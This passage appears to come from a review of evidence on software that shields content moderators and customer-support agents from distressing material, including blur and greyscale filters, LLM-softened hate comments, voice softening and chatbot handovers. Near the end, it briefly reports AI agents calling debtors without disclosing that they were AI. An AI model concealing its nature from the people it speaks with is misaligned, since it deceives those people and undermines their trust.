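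Companies adopted these tools before there was much evidence for them. In 2019 Microsoft released a video moderation tool with black-and-white and blur settings, and Facebook gave its moderators controls to blur images and video or mute the sound. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, looked for an evaluation of Microsoft's tool and found none.

### Greyscale and blur in Google's review queues

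The first experiment on working moderators took place at Google. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, altered the images in a live review system. Moderators worked with ordinary images for two weeks, then 76 switched to greyscale and 37 to blur for two more weeks. Those in the greyscale group could bring back the colour, and those in the blur group could hold the mouse over an image to see the original. At the end of each period, moderators filled in a questionnaire that scores positive feelings, such as excitement, separately from negative ones, such as fear.

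According to the summary in Lewitzka and Takarangi's *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026), greyscale raised positive mood, and moderators said it lessened the impact of the images. Blur lowered positive mood, and moderators found it frustrating. Neither changed negative mood. Das and colleagues report that moderators who used greyscale still caught the most violent images.

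These results are weaker than they look, because no group kept ordinary images for all four weeks. The second fortnight may have brought milder material, or moderators may have enjoyed a change they expected to help them. Only positive mood improved, which suggests that greyscale made the work a little more pleasant, not that it protected moderators from distress. However, the groups were probably too small to show a modest change in negative mood.

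Lewitzka and Takarangi's review includes no later test on working moderators, and nobody appears to have published one since. Later studies used volunteers who played the role of moderators for about an hour or less.

### Blur that lifts under the cursor

Das and colleagues thought blur might work better if moderators could remove it only where they needed to. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort images as sexual, graphic, safe or other, and assigned about 100 people to each of six versions of the task. One group saw ordinary images, and two saw a medium or strong blur that they could not change. The other three groups started with the strong blur. One could adjust it with a slider, another could click to clear small areas permanently, and the third could hover the mouse to clear them temporarily.

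Compared with ordinary images, fixed blur lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points at the medium level and 26.9 points at the strong level. Accuracy was 4.5 points lower with the slider, which could have been due to chance, and almost unchanged with clicking or hovering. The adjustable versions did not noticeably slow people down. People with the slider reported a more positive mood afterwards than those who saw ordinary images, while people with a fixed blur did not.

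The slider may help as much by giving people control as by showing them less. A psychologist on Facebook's staff made this argument about the company's own settings, saying that simply having them helps. But the experiment exposed people to very little violence. Each person saw nine images, only three of them violent, and about half of the researchers' collection was cartoons and other synthetic pictures. A typical participant probably saw one or two realistic images of violence.

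Lee and colleagues extended the method to video in 2024 and added a filter that makes footage look like a cartoon. *HateBuffer* reports that, in their study, greyscale and blur kept accuracy close to that for unaltered video, and participants considered the cartoon filter effective at reducing negative emotions. It gives no accuracy result for the cartoon filter, which removes fine detail that a moderator may need, for example to tell whether a wound is real.

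Besançon and colleagues found in 2020 that most of the colour and painting effects they tried made surgical photographs less repulsive. But Lewitzka and Takarangi point out that the participants saw each photograph with and without a filter, so they could guess which version the researchers expected them to find less disgusting.

### Two larger experiments found no benefit

Lewitzka and Takarangi avoided this problem by showing each person only one version. They randomly assigned 309 Mechanical Turk workers to ordinary, greyscale or blurred images and asked them to judge 32 pictures against rules modelled on Facebook's. Most of the pictures showed disturbing things such as dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. Afterwards the participants read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures involuntarily came to mind. The earlier blur studies had not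 counted these intrusive memories.

The task increased people's anxiety and worsened their mood by about the same amount in all three groups. Under the researchers' standard statistical assumptions, the mood and anxiety results were about 17 to 25 times more likely if the format made no difference than if it did, which is fairly strong evidence against a benefit. The blur group had about 42% more intrusive memories than the group with ordinary images, but the uncertainty range included a small reduction.

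In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own image format, as Facebook's moderators can. Only 16% chose greyscale and 14% chose blur. Half of those who kept the ordinary images said they wanted to make accurate decisions. Mood, anxiety and the number of intrusive memories were again similar whatever people chose. People who had chosen greyscale or blur found their intrusive memories slightly more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people tend to choose those formats.

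About two thirds of the greyscale users and half of the blur users nevertheless said the filter had made the images less impactful. A platform that surveyed its moderators about a blur tool could get favourable answers even if the tool did nothing for their mood or anxiety.

The lack of benefit may be because people fill in what they cannot see. Participants with blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the missing details. However, people who had chosen an altered format remembered the images less vividly, so imagination did not restore everything. The researchers did not manipulate how much people imagined, so they could not show that imagining caused the result.

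The blur was also weak by design, because the researchers adjusted it, or replaced the picture, until test participants could tell what each picture showed. A stronger blur might have protected people better, but Das and colleagues' results suggest that it would also have made them much less accurate. This is the basic problem with a fixed blur, since the details that upset a moderator are often the ones that determine whether a picture breaks the rules. Adjustable blur may avoid this problem, but Lewitzka and Takarangi's experiments did not test it.

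### Hiding the target and softening the insult

*HateBuffer*, a paper from the South Korean university KAIST, describes a system that changes the words of a hostile comment. It does not blur the letters, because a comment's effect comes mostly from its meaning and blurring would only make it harder to read. The system first covers the target of the comment with a grey box, then replaces the most offensive expression with a milder one. In the paper's example, a comment blames women for Korea's "downfall", and the moderator sees a grey box instead of "women" and "embarrassing moment" instead of "downfall". Clicking on either reveals the original.

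To make the replacements, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o for ten milder versions of each comment. They discarded any that scored too low on similarity to the original meaning, then picked three by hand. Moderators could switch between the three if one read awkwardly. Harmless comments got the same grey boxes and substitute phrases, so participants could not use the markings to guess whether a comment was harmless.

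Eighty people then judged 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. Only 11 of the participants had moderated before. Each group of 20 saw a different version. The mood score in the table runs from −24 to 24, and recall is the share of hateful comments that participants deleted.

| Version | Severity rating (1 to 5) | Fall in mood | Rise in fatigue | Accuracy | Recall | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
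| Original text | 3.94 | 10.1 | 6.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 18.1 |
| Insult softened | 3.66 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on click | 3.58 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 25.2 |

All three altered versions made the hateful comments seem less severe, but people who read them felt about as bad and as tired afterwards as people who read the originals. None of the differences in mood, fatigue, accuracy or recall was statistically significant. With 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large effects, so it is much weaker evidence against a benefit than Lewitzka and Takarangi's experiments with images.

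Participants themselves were more positive. Three quarters of those who were shown softened insults said the feature protected their wellbeing, and some said the full system gave them time to prepare before reading the original. Others thought it kept them from absorbing the commenters' opinions. One person who had read the unaltered comments began to wonder whether the baseball players under attack had really done something wrong. The questionnaires measured mood and fatigue, so they would not have detected an effect on opinions.

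Time to prepare may not help. Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister found in 2023 that Instagram's warning screens made people anxious before they saw a picture but did not soften their reaction to it. Most participants in the KAIST study thought the reveal buttons were useful for making decisions, but half or more did not think the buttons protected their wellbeing.

The researchers suggest that softened text failed to improve mood because people spent longer on it. They took 44% longer to get through the comments with softened insults, partly because they were working out what the original had said. The group with hidden targets worked as fast as the group with the original text, so their results are a rough test of this explanation. Their mood fell least and their fatigue rose least, which fits the explanation. But these differences could be chance, and the same group also missed the most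 hate speech.

On a real platform, a moderator working at the speeds in the study would need about 157 minutes to meet a quota of 600 comments with softened insults, instead of 108. If the employer kept the quota, moderators would have less time for breaks or would have to rush. If it lowered the quota to match the slower pace, they would read about 31% fewer hostile comments per hour, which could help them more than the softer wording does.

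### Replacing the target with a fictional character

Jafari and Allan, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried a more drastic change in *Reducing the Emotional Distress of Content Moderators through LLM-based Target Substitution*. They used a language model to replace the people a comment attacked, and details associated with them, with fictional equivalents. In their harmless example, a complaint about bakers who ruin bread becomes one about hobbits who ruin lembas, the elves' bread in Tolkien's novels.

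Twenty-five students who were women, Muslims or members of the LGBTQ community each judged 40 comments, half about their own community and half about others. Half of the comments in each set had fictional targets. The students rated how distressing they found each comment on a ten-point scale. Fictional targets lowered the average rating by 15% for comments about the students' own communities and by 26% for the rest.

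Accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Eight out of every ten comments were hateful, so calling every comment hateful without reading it would have been more accurate, at 80%. Five language models that judged a much larger set of the altered comments also became less accurate, by 22% on average. Since software cannot get bored or upset, the substitution itself must have removed information needed for the decision.

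### Why distress fell in one study and mood did not in the other

Part of the disagreement comes from what the two studies measured. Jafari and Allan asked about each comment as people read it, while the KAIST researchers measured mood after all 100. People in the KAIST study also found individual comments less severe when the software had altered them, so the two studies agree on immediate reactions. It is still unclear whether milder reactions to single comments add up to a better mood at the end of a session. Jafari and Allan did ask about this, but only 12 people answered every question. Their distress typically rose by two points over a session of ten original comments, and by one point over a session of ten altered ones.

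The Massachusetts students also saw both kinds of comment and could easily tell them apart. They may have rated a comment about hobbits as less distressing because they guessed that the researchers expected it. Each KAIST participant saw only one version, so such guessing was less of a problem.

Fictional targets may have reduced distress partly because people no longer recognised the hate. In the KAIST study, participants often guessed the original insult from its replacement, which helped them stay accurate but also brought the insult to mind. If this explanation is right, software can spare moderators only the parts of an insult that they don't need to make a decision. Jafari and Allan could test this by checking whether distress in their data also fell for altered comments that people judged correctly.

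Contrary to what one might expect, fictional targets reduced distress more when a comment attacked another group than when it attacked the reader's own. But this comparison is imperfect, because eight of the nine LGBTQ participants were also women and may have felt targeted by comments that the study counted as being about another group.

### How a softened item can lead to the wrong decision

Whether a comment is hate speech often depends on its target, so when the target is hidden, a moderator has to guess or click to reveal it. One KAIST participant said that the comment about Korea's downfall would be acceptable if it blamed criminals instead of women.

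Sometimes the name for a group is itself the insult, as with the slurs commenters had used for Chinese and Japanese people and a word that combines "feminist" with "Nazi". When the software hid these words or replaced them with neutral ones, participants kept some comments that they wanted to delete when they reviewed their decisions in interviews. Participants who could reveal the originals caught more of these comments.

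Softening can also make moderators too strict. A participant who read softened insults said she often imagined the worst case and deleted the comment. The averages in the table suggest that this was a wider pattern. Because half of the comments were hateful, accuracy and recall together show how many harmless ones each group deleted. People who read the original text deleted about two out of 50, while those with the full system deleted six or seven. These extra wrongful deletions are why accuracy did not improve despite the full system's higher recall.

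Altered images can also be misread. Lewitzka and Takarangi suggest that a viewer might mistake a spilled liquid in a greyscale picture for blood, or a blurred sleeping person for a corpse. Their participants were almost equally accurate with all three formats, but the researchers tested this on only 14 pictures, which they had chosen because nearly everyone recognised the violation in every format. Results from such easy pictures can't show that blurring is safe for borderline images.

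Moderators who see rewritten text may underrate its severity. Jafari and Allan asked participants to rate how intense each comment was, using the three levels of Facebook's hate speech policy as a guide. Ratings fell by 24% when the targets were fictional, although the people who wrote the comments had been just as hostile. A platform that based its penalties on such ratings would punish some users too lightly. Softening a threat could be more dangerous still if it hid how specific the threat was.

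In both studies, people had also marked or checked the targets in the comments beforehand, and the KAIST researchers chose the paraphrases themselves. A live platform would not have this help and would have to rely on software to find the hostile words. The comments that reach moderators are often the hardest for software, so it would sometimes leave an insult visible or cover a harmless word.

Rewriting text also complicates appeals, because a user who contests a deletion will defend the words they wrote, and the moderator may have judged a different version. A sensible rule would be to show the original before any final decision on an appeal or a report to the police, though this would reduce protection for the people who handle those cases.

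### Calming pictures and imaginary glass

Other aids try to help the moderator without changing the content. Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe versus aww*, asked more than 300 experienced moderators to judge 200 invented text posts, and showed them pictures of baby animals or impressive landscapes during breaks. The pictures did not help. *HateBuffer* describes the result as no positive effect, while McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, report that stress and distress increased. Cook and colleagues attribute this to negative emotions that build up over a career and cancel out most of the benefit, noting that people who had moderated for longer had a worse time. They also suggest that compassion fatigue may play a part.

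Lee and colleagues found the opposite. People who labelled footage of car accidents had fewer negative emotions when their breaks included pleasant videos of scenery or baby animals. The results may differ because Cook and colleagues used sexist, racist and threatening text, or because the participants had done such work for different lengths of time. Neither result is much evidence about ordinary breaks, which give moderators time away from the queue whatever they look at.

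McDonough and colleagues tested advice that circulates among journalists to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. The glass is meant to make the images feel further away. They gave 202 Mechanical Turk workers a moderation task much like Lewitzka and Takarangi's. About half received the instruction, described how the glass would look on their own desk, and got three reminders during the task.

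Anxiety rose by about five points in both groups, on a scale from 6 to 24, and mood worsened by similar amounts. The groups had about the same number of intrusive memories during five minutes of reading, with an average of 9.4 in the glass group and 9.9 in the control group. People who imagined the glass did not feel further from the images either. One participant remarked that they were already safe because it was all on a computer.

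The glass group did rate their intrusive memories as less vivid, less unwanted and less intrusive, but this may not mean that anyone was better protected. Only people who had at least one such memory gave ratings. Judging by the sample sizes behind the statistics, these were 80 of the 100 people in the glass group and 68 of the 102 in the control group. If the additional people in the glass group had only faint memories, they would have lowered the group's average ratings.

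The 40 people who thought the glass had helped became more anxious during the task than the 60 who did not, perhaps because more sensitive people were more eager to believe in it. McDonough and colleagues conclude that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators, because it could give them a false sense of protection. A moderator who finds it comforting loses little by using it, but an employer should not count it as a safety measure.

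### What a short simulation can show about years of work

Researchers can use simulations to compare people who differ only in the tool they used, which was not possible in the Google study. Simulations are also a reasonable way to test whether a tool has any immediate effect. The tasks clearly upset people, so a working tool could have reduced their distress. Fourteen real moderators reviewed the simulation that Lewitzka and Takarangi used and said it accurately reflected their role.

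However, participants saw only 24 disturbing images, which a moderator with 300 hostile items in an eight-hour shift would get through in less than 40 minutes. They had no production quota and no job to lose, and they could stop whenever they liked. None of the images were illegal, and there was no video. Only about one in 17 participants said they had any experience of moderation, which may have meant removing spam.

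A tool that shows no benefit in half an hour could still help over several years. McDonough and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect half that size. A small benefit on each item might add up over hundreds of thousands of items. An early benefit could just as easily wear off as moderators got used to the tool or learned to ignore it. Studies in which people do the task once cannot test either possibility, and participants' mood a few minutes later is a poor guide to whether a moderator will develop a lasting illness.

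Asking people to watch for intrusive memories may also produce more of them. This affects every group, so the comparison between groups is still fair, but the counts are not a reliable estimate of how often moderators have such memories.

Adjustable tools have the strongest case for another trial with working moderators, because they preserved accuracy in the simulations. The trial would need to record how much of each item people uncovered. In the KAIST study, one participant revealed only two original insults, while another checked everything because he felt responsible for the decision. Under a strict accuracy target, most moderators might also check everything, so they would see all the original material and spend extra time clicking.

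## Support agents and abusive customers

In early 2024 UA Zensen, a Japanese federation of retail and service unions, asked its members whether a customer had harassed them in the previous two years. Of the 33,133 who replied, 46.8% said yes, down from 56.7% in 2020, according to the federation's *カスタマーハラスメント対策に関するＵＡゼンセンの取り組み報告* (2024). The federation presumes that publicity and company policies caused the decline, although 42.2% of respondents said their employer had taken no particular measures.

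When asked which kind of incident they remembered best, 39.8% of the harassed workers chose verbal abuse and 14.7% chose threats or intimidation. Half said they stayed upset afterwards. Of the 15,508 harassed workers, 193 reported a period of poor sleep and 123 went to a clinic for stress-related illness. These numbers are probably too low, because each person could choose only one effect. Jiji Press' *カスハラ、マニュアル策定求める 法整備で義務付けも* (2024) reports that harassed workers had clearly higher average stress scores. But people who are already stressed may also be quicker to see a rude customer as a harasser.

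About 80% of the respondents worked in retail, so the survey mostly describes abuse in shops. It is only a rough guide to the abuse support agents face, because customers cannot hit them.

Companies now sell software that makes angry callers sound calmer, answers hostile emails without involving a person, or suggests better replies so that fewer customers get angry. Companies also use chatbots to handle customers before an agent does, which may make more customers angry.

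### Softening an angry voice

In June 2024 SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms company with its own call centres, announced that it was developing software to make angry callers sound calmer. It planned to sell the product by March 2026 and launched it as SoftVoice on February 2 that year.

SoftBank (2026) explains that the software analyses features of the caller's voice, such as pitch and intensity, and converts an aggressive tone into a calmer one during the call. The words stay the same. Nearshore Americas' *Softbank Develops AI Tool which ‘Cools Down’ Angry Customer Calls*, written while the system was in development, says that the software lowers high-pitched women's voices and raises men's. The developers trained it on 60,000 hours of recordings, including some of people shouting, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026).

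In SoftBank's tests, an index of how angry callers sounded fell by more than 30%, with no measurable harm to call quality or to the time agents took. Asia News Network reports what is presumably the same result as a fall of over 30% in employees' "mental burdens", but SoftBank's narrower claim is easier to believe. Raters found that the altered voices sounded calmer, but SoftBank does not say how many raters there were or whether they were agents on real calls.

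Softening a customer's voice may not make the agent feel better. In the KAIST experiment with rewritten comments, people found the altered versions milder but felt just as bad afterward as people who had read the originals. Sound could be different, because a shout is unpleasant even before the listener understands the words. A softened voice also leaves the listener nothing to guess at, unlike the rewritten comments. Testing this would require measuring agents' stress over several weeks with and without the software, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

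SoftVoice can also play automated warnings, in three stages, to callers who are abusive or stay on the line too long. These may help agents more than the calmer voice, which leaves the insulting words unchanged. In UA Zensen's survey, 11.1% of harassed workers said the incident they remembered best was a customer who kept them occupied for a long time, up from 7.8% in 2020. A company can also use a recorded message to rebuke a caller when its rules require the agent to stay polite.

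A SoftBank official told reporters that it is often hard to tell harassment from a legitimate complaint, so it makes sense to remove the upsetting tone and keep the content. This also limits the harm from mistakes. If the software mistakes a loud caller for an abusive one, the agent hears a quieter voice and the caller still gets help. But agents may lose some useful information, since anger can show how urgent a problem is.

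### Keeping hostile email away from agents

LY Corporation runs messaging, shopping and payment services in Japan. Its 700 support agents handle 3.3 million inquiries a year, and it uses software from the American company Salesforce to answer some of its email. Salesforce describes the results in *AI agents reply to LY Corporation’s service emails, reducing rep burnout*, and it has a commercial interest in presenting them favourably.

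The software works out what the customer wants, such as a refund or help with logging in. It then looks up the customer's records and LY's help articles, writes a reply and sends it. If it cannot deal with the request, it passes the email to an agent with the earlier messages and a suggested next step. When it detects abusive language, it keeps the message from the agents and sends the customer a polite reply saying that live help is not immediately available and suggesting other ways to get support.

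Salesforce says that the software resolves about 48,000 emails a month and has cut agents' workload nearly in half. But 48,000 is only about 37% of the roughly 130,000 customer emails LY receives each month. To reach nearly half, Salesforce may also be counting the 40,000 spam emails that the software filters out, which would bring the share to 52%. Salesforce puts the spam filter's accuracy at 99.9% but gives no such figure for the abuse filter. It does not say how many hostile emails there were or how many still get through, and although the title refers to burnout, it gives no measure of it.

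LY's system also removes routine emails, so the hostile share of what remains depends on how well the abuse filter works. Suppose 5% of the 130,000 emails, or 6,500, are hostile. If the software resolves 48,000 harmless emails and the abuse filter catches nothing, the hostile share rises to 7.9%. To bring it back to 5%, the filter would have to catch about 39% of the hostile emails, because the software resolves about 39% of the harmless ones. A good filter could easily catch more than that, and agents would then see a lower share of hostile email than before.

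The filter could also move abuse to other channels. Salesforce's example of a hostile message is "Fix this now!", which might come from someone with an urgent problem. If the software blocks that person's email and suggests another way to get in touch, they may be angrier when they reach an agent. LY's agents also answer phones and chats, so the company would need to count abuse across all three channels to know whether they receive less of it.

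### Better answers and calmer customers

Some software is designed to prevent customers from getting angry. The best-known study of such software is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, change or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who already had it with those still waiting.

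Customers were more polite to agents who had the assistant, and fewer of them asked to speak to a manager. An earlier version of the paper also reported that fewer agents quit, but this result is harder to trust because an agent quits only once, so researchers can't compare the same person's behaviour before and after. Average politeness could also rise without any drop in abuse, if mildly irritated customers became friendly while the few who threaten agents carried on as before.

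Still, better answers could plausibly prevent some abuse. Customers lose patience when they wait a long time, get a wrong answer or have to explain a problem again. An assistant can give a new agent the answer an experienced colleague would offer, so the agent solves the problem before the customer loses their temper. Without the assistant, a hesitant agent might need several attempts to reach the same answer.

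UA Zensen's survey gives a rough idea of how much abuse better replies could prevent. Asked what had set the customer off, 19.3% of harassed workers blamed a mistake in the service and 15.1% a misunderstanding by the customer. Better replies might prevent some of these cases, but they would do little about the 26.7% in which workers thought the customer was venting or being malicious, or the 6.8% blamed on a faulty product. Another 17.3% of workers did not know the cause. These are the workers' own explanations, and most come from shops.

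It helps to ask agents how they feel, because politer customers do not necessarily make them happier. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas (2025) did this at a meal delivery company that introduced AI for its chat service. Agents who worked only in chat felt better, especially newer and weaker ones, but those who also worked in other channels felt worse. Going back to phone or email without the tool may have made that work seem harder. Introducing an AI assistant in only some channels could therefore make some agents less happy, even if every chat goes more smoothly.

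In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of assistant at a Chinese electricity company. They spent a week at one of its call centres and interviewed 13 agents. The assistant transcribed calls, filled in forms and labelled customers' emotions. Agents liked not having to remember addresses, and one whose headset had failed got through a call by reading the transcript. But the software struggled with accents and split up phone numbers, and its drafts were often so wordy that writing from scratch would have been quicker.

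The assistant was least useful with upset customers. One agent said that a heated call might last over 30 minutes, while the transcript stopped after 10 or 15. She also said that the emotion labels were based on volume and often marked a normal voice as a bad attitude. Most agents ignored the labels because they could hear when a customer was angry. Qin and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant had made the job more or less stressful overall. Their interviews concern a tool that supports agents during calls, so they provide no evidence about customers who arrive angry from a chatbot.

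### What Alibaba's chatbot passed on

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports the best evidence on chatbots, a randomised experiment at Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba gave about half of 647 support agents an AI system that could talk to customers on its own. The system handled only certain types of request, which made up 5.8% of all chats. The agents supervised it and could take over at any time, and an algorithm prompted them to do so when the request was too difficult or the customer seemed frustrated.

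In chats that the AI was allowed to handle, average customer satisfaction ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale than for agents without the system. Chats were about 15% shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem.

The researchers then compared each kind of handover with similar chats that people had handled from start to finish. They interpreted their coefficients for chat length as percentages, but the coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so the table shows converted values. For example, the paper's 40.8% for frustrated customers becomes about 50%.

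| What happened | Share of AI chats | Chat length | Rating | Customers returning within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found the request too difficult | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Agent stepped in before the algorithm | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points |
| AI finished the chat alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |

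The 3.2-point fall in returning customers could be due to chance. The difference between the first two rows is much clearer. Agents could recover a chat when the AI lacked the answer, but did much worse when the customer was already frustrated.

Agents also put less effort into chats with frustrated customers. They replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions, though they showed about as much empathy as in other chats. The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. Agents may also be protecting themselves from an unpleasant conversation. Alibaba paid no quality bonus for any of these chats, which could have reduced effort generally but does not explain why agents tried less with frustrated customers.

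The 50% figure probably overstates the AI's effect on these customers. Agents were given the system by lottery, but chats fell into the frustrated group because of the customers' moods. Although the researchers matched these chats to others on twelve features of the customer, agent and request, they couldn't restrict the comparison to people who would have become just as angry with a human, and some customers are angry before anyone answers. The overall fall of 0.41 points does not have this problem, because it comes from comparing all eligible chats in both groups.

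Roughly 340 agents handled these 954 difficult chats over 17 days, an average of fewer than three each. An agent who handled a few dozen chats a day might barely have noticed them. The burden on each agent would grow if Alibaba let the AI handle more types of request and kept fewer agents, although newer models would probably fail less often than a system from 2024.

The agents' other work went slightly better. In chats that the AI was not allowed to handle, agents with the system got ratings 0.09 points higher and finished 1.8% faster. They switched between conversations less often, so each customer got more of their attention. This benefit depended on agents both supervising the AI and handling their own chats. Having some agents supervise full-time might have helped Alibaba spot trouble sooner, but the paper warns that constant contact with frustrated customers could exhaust them.

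The timing of the handover may matter more than who supervises the chat. Agents usually stepped in early, when customers were only moderately annoyed, whereas the algorithm tended to detect frustration late in the chat. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) suggests giving customers faster access to a person after a chatbot fails to help them. Earlier handovers would send more chats to agents, but each chat should be less unpleasant.

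### Complaints about AI in South Korean call centres

South Korean banks, card companies and public agencies began rapidly introducing AI phone services in about 2023, and their call centre workers have complained about them since. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports a survey of 168 of these workers that the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions ran from September to November 2025 and released in January 2026. Of those surveyed, 63.1% said they had dealt with complaints about their employer's AI system. The average number of complaints a day rose by 18%, from 8.55 before the AI was introduced to 10.08 afterwards.

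Some of the 168 worked at call centres that had not introduced AI. Lee does not say how many, but most of the percentages work out to whole numbers of people if 130 workers had AI and 38 did not. According to the article, 23.7% of workers had expected AI to improve their conditions, while 60.8% said conditions had got worse. The first figure matches 9 of the 38 and the second matches 79 of the 130, so these are probably two different groups. If so, the survey shows what workers with AI experienced, but not whether their hopes had been disappointed.

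The before-and-after figures have other weaknesses. Workers seem to have recalled from memory how many complaints they used to get, sometimes years earlier, and people who dislike a change may remember the past too fondly. It is unclear how the union's institute found its respondents. A complaint is not necessarily abuse, although workers described 34.6% of the complaints about AI as angry and 58.5% as irritated. The increase of one or two complaints a day is small enough that other changes, such as a new product or a price rise, could explain it.

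However, The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like* reports that the same survey found agents took fewer but longer calls after AI arrived. Complaints therefore became a larger part of the job than the 18% suggests. Lee Young-sun, who works for Hana Bank, told the paper that she used to take about 200 calls a day and now takes 120 to 130. If the average worker's calls had fallen by as much, complaints would have risen from about 4% of calls to 8%.

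She also said that calls now last two or three times as long. Taken literally, that would mean she spends 25% to 90% more time on the phone each day, which is hard to fit into a shift unless she used to have long gaps between calls, so her numbers are best read as a rough description of harder work. Many of the longer calls are not hostile. Some come from older customers who need help installing an app, which can take up to an hour.

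The newspaper's interviews are more useful for explaining how a phone system makes customers angry. One bank's software accepted only the polite Korean forms of "yes" and "no", and a customer who eventually reached a person asked why he had to be polite to a machine. Nam Mi-kyung, who works for the tax service, said she often could not tell from the record of the AI conversation what the customer wanted, so she had to ask again, and "that makes them angry". Salesforce says LY's agents receive the full history and a suggested next step, which should avoid this problem if the history is readable.

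Customers also find ways around the AI. At one card company, they select the lost-card option because it connects them quickly, then ask about something else. Agents on that line must deal with people who have had to trick the system to reach them.

The article draws on 15 interviews, six of them with call centre workers, at least some of whom are active in disputes over layoffs. Their accounts are still easy to believe, because customers complain about the same things. The union federation's institute also surveyed 706 people who had used AI phone services, and found that 18% were satisfied and 54.2% were dissatisfied.

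Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service*, studied a large telecoms company that replaced its push-button phone menus with a voice-based AI. Customers temporarily asked for a person more often, but complaints fell and stayed lower. Complaints and requests for a person both rose when the software failed to recognise what customers said. The study compared the AI with menus that many people disliked, so it doesn't show that callers prefer AI to a human agent. It does suggest that an AI service that understands callers can annoy them less than the menu it replaces.

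### Agents mistaken for bots

Some callers now insult support agents because they think the agents are AI. Jessica Lindsey takes American Express calls for the outsourcing firm Concentrix. Customers regularly shout at her to put them through to a real person, according to Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*, which retells interviews by Bloomberg. She coughs or giggles to show that she is human, or asks what she could say to prove it. Many callers still yell at her and hang up, and she has sometimes ended up in tears.

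Seth, another Concentrix agent, said someone asks him about once a week whether he is an AI. One customer spent 20 minutes questioning him about things like his hobbies. Seth partly blamed his employer for making agents follow a script so closely that they sound like machines. A company could fix this by letting agents talk more freely at the start of a call, without changing its software.

In South Korea, a card company agent whom The Korea Times calls Lee Eun-young said that about a quarter of her calls now open with complaints about the AI. One man accused her of collecting easy money while machines did the work. A call centre worker at the Korea Student Aid Foundation, a public body that handles student loans, said callers often abused agents because it had been so hard to reach one. BizHankook's *'Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs'* reports that the foundation plans to cut these agents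 from 199 to 148, about seven months after introducing AI across the call centre. If callers are angry about the wait for a person, having fewer agents could make them angrier.

These stories show that the abuse happens and why, but not how often, because agents remember the worst calls and reporters look for them. Seth's figure of once a week is also very different from Lee Eun-young's figure of a quarter of all calls, even allowing for the different complaints they describe.

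Chatbots also receive some abuse that would otherwise go to human agents. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 American adults for Parloa, which sells AI customer service. More than half said they had tried to get past a chatbot, many by shouting "human" or "person", and 17% had resorted to swearing. Some may have calmed down by the time an agent answered, while others were probably angrier than if they had reached one immediately. The survey does not show which was more common.

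A company could also deliberately assign unpleasant conversations to software. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two randomised experiments at a loan collection firm, where AI agents did the emotional work of calling debtors without revealing that they were AI. The researchers were interested in economic performance. Using AI this way could spare staff some of the most hostile calls, though debtors who discovered the deception might take their anger out on the next person who rang.

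### Why assistants and chatbots have different effects

Evidence that suggested replies make customers friendlier is little help in predicting the effect of putting a chatbot in front of agents. Software that suggests replies helps agents with the customers they already have, while a chatbot changes which customers reach them. It solves easy problems such as password resets, so agents hear from fewer grateful customers, and those who do get through have often already tried and failed to get help. Agents could therefore meet more anger in a day even if they were politer, faster and better informed than before.

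ICMI's trade article *AI Took the Easy Calls. Now Your Best Agents Are Leaving* argues that easy calls used to give agents a rest between difficult ones. It offers no data of its own on why agents leave, but its invented example helps in estimating agents' exposure to abuse. A call centre gets 100,000 calls a month, averaging six minutes each, and AI takes over 60,000 of them. Suppose 3,000 of the calls are abusive, all of these still reach a person, and the calls left to agents average 12 minutes.

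The total work falls from 10,000 hours to 8,000, so the company needs only 20% fewer agents, even though calls have fallen by 60%. An agent who is on the phone for a full eight-hour shift used to take 80 calls, of which 2.4 were abusive. Now the agent takes 40, of which three are abusive, a 25% increase in abusive calls per shift. If abusive calls have doubled in length like the others, the time spent with abusive callers rises from about 14 minutes per shift to 36.

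This differs from moderation under a fixed quota, where the number of hostile items per person rises with the hostile share. Here the share rises from 3% to 7.5%, but calls are longer, so each agent takes fewer of them in a shift, which limits the number of abusive customers. A manager who cut staff by 60% to match the fall in calls would leave half the work undone. Callers would then wait longer and have another reason to be angry. Lee Young-sun says her employer does reduce staff based on the number of calls.

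The example assumes that AI removes no abusive calls and causes no new ones. If the chatbot solved problems quickly enough to prevent half of the abuse, agents would get fewer abusive calls than before. If it annoyed 1% of the 40,000 remaining callers into abusing the agent, agents would get 400 more abusive calls, an increase of 13%. The quality of the chatbot and the speed of the handover could therefore determine whether agents are better or worse off.

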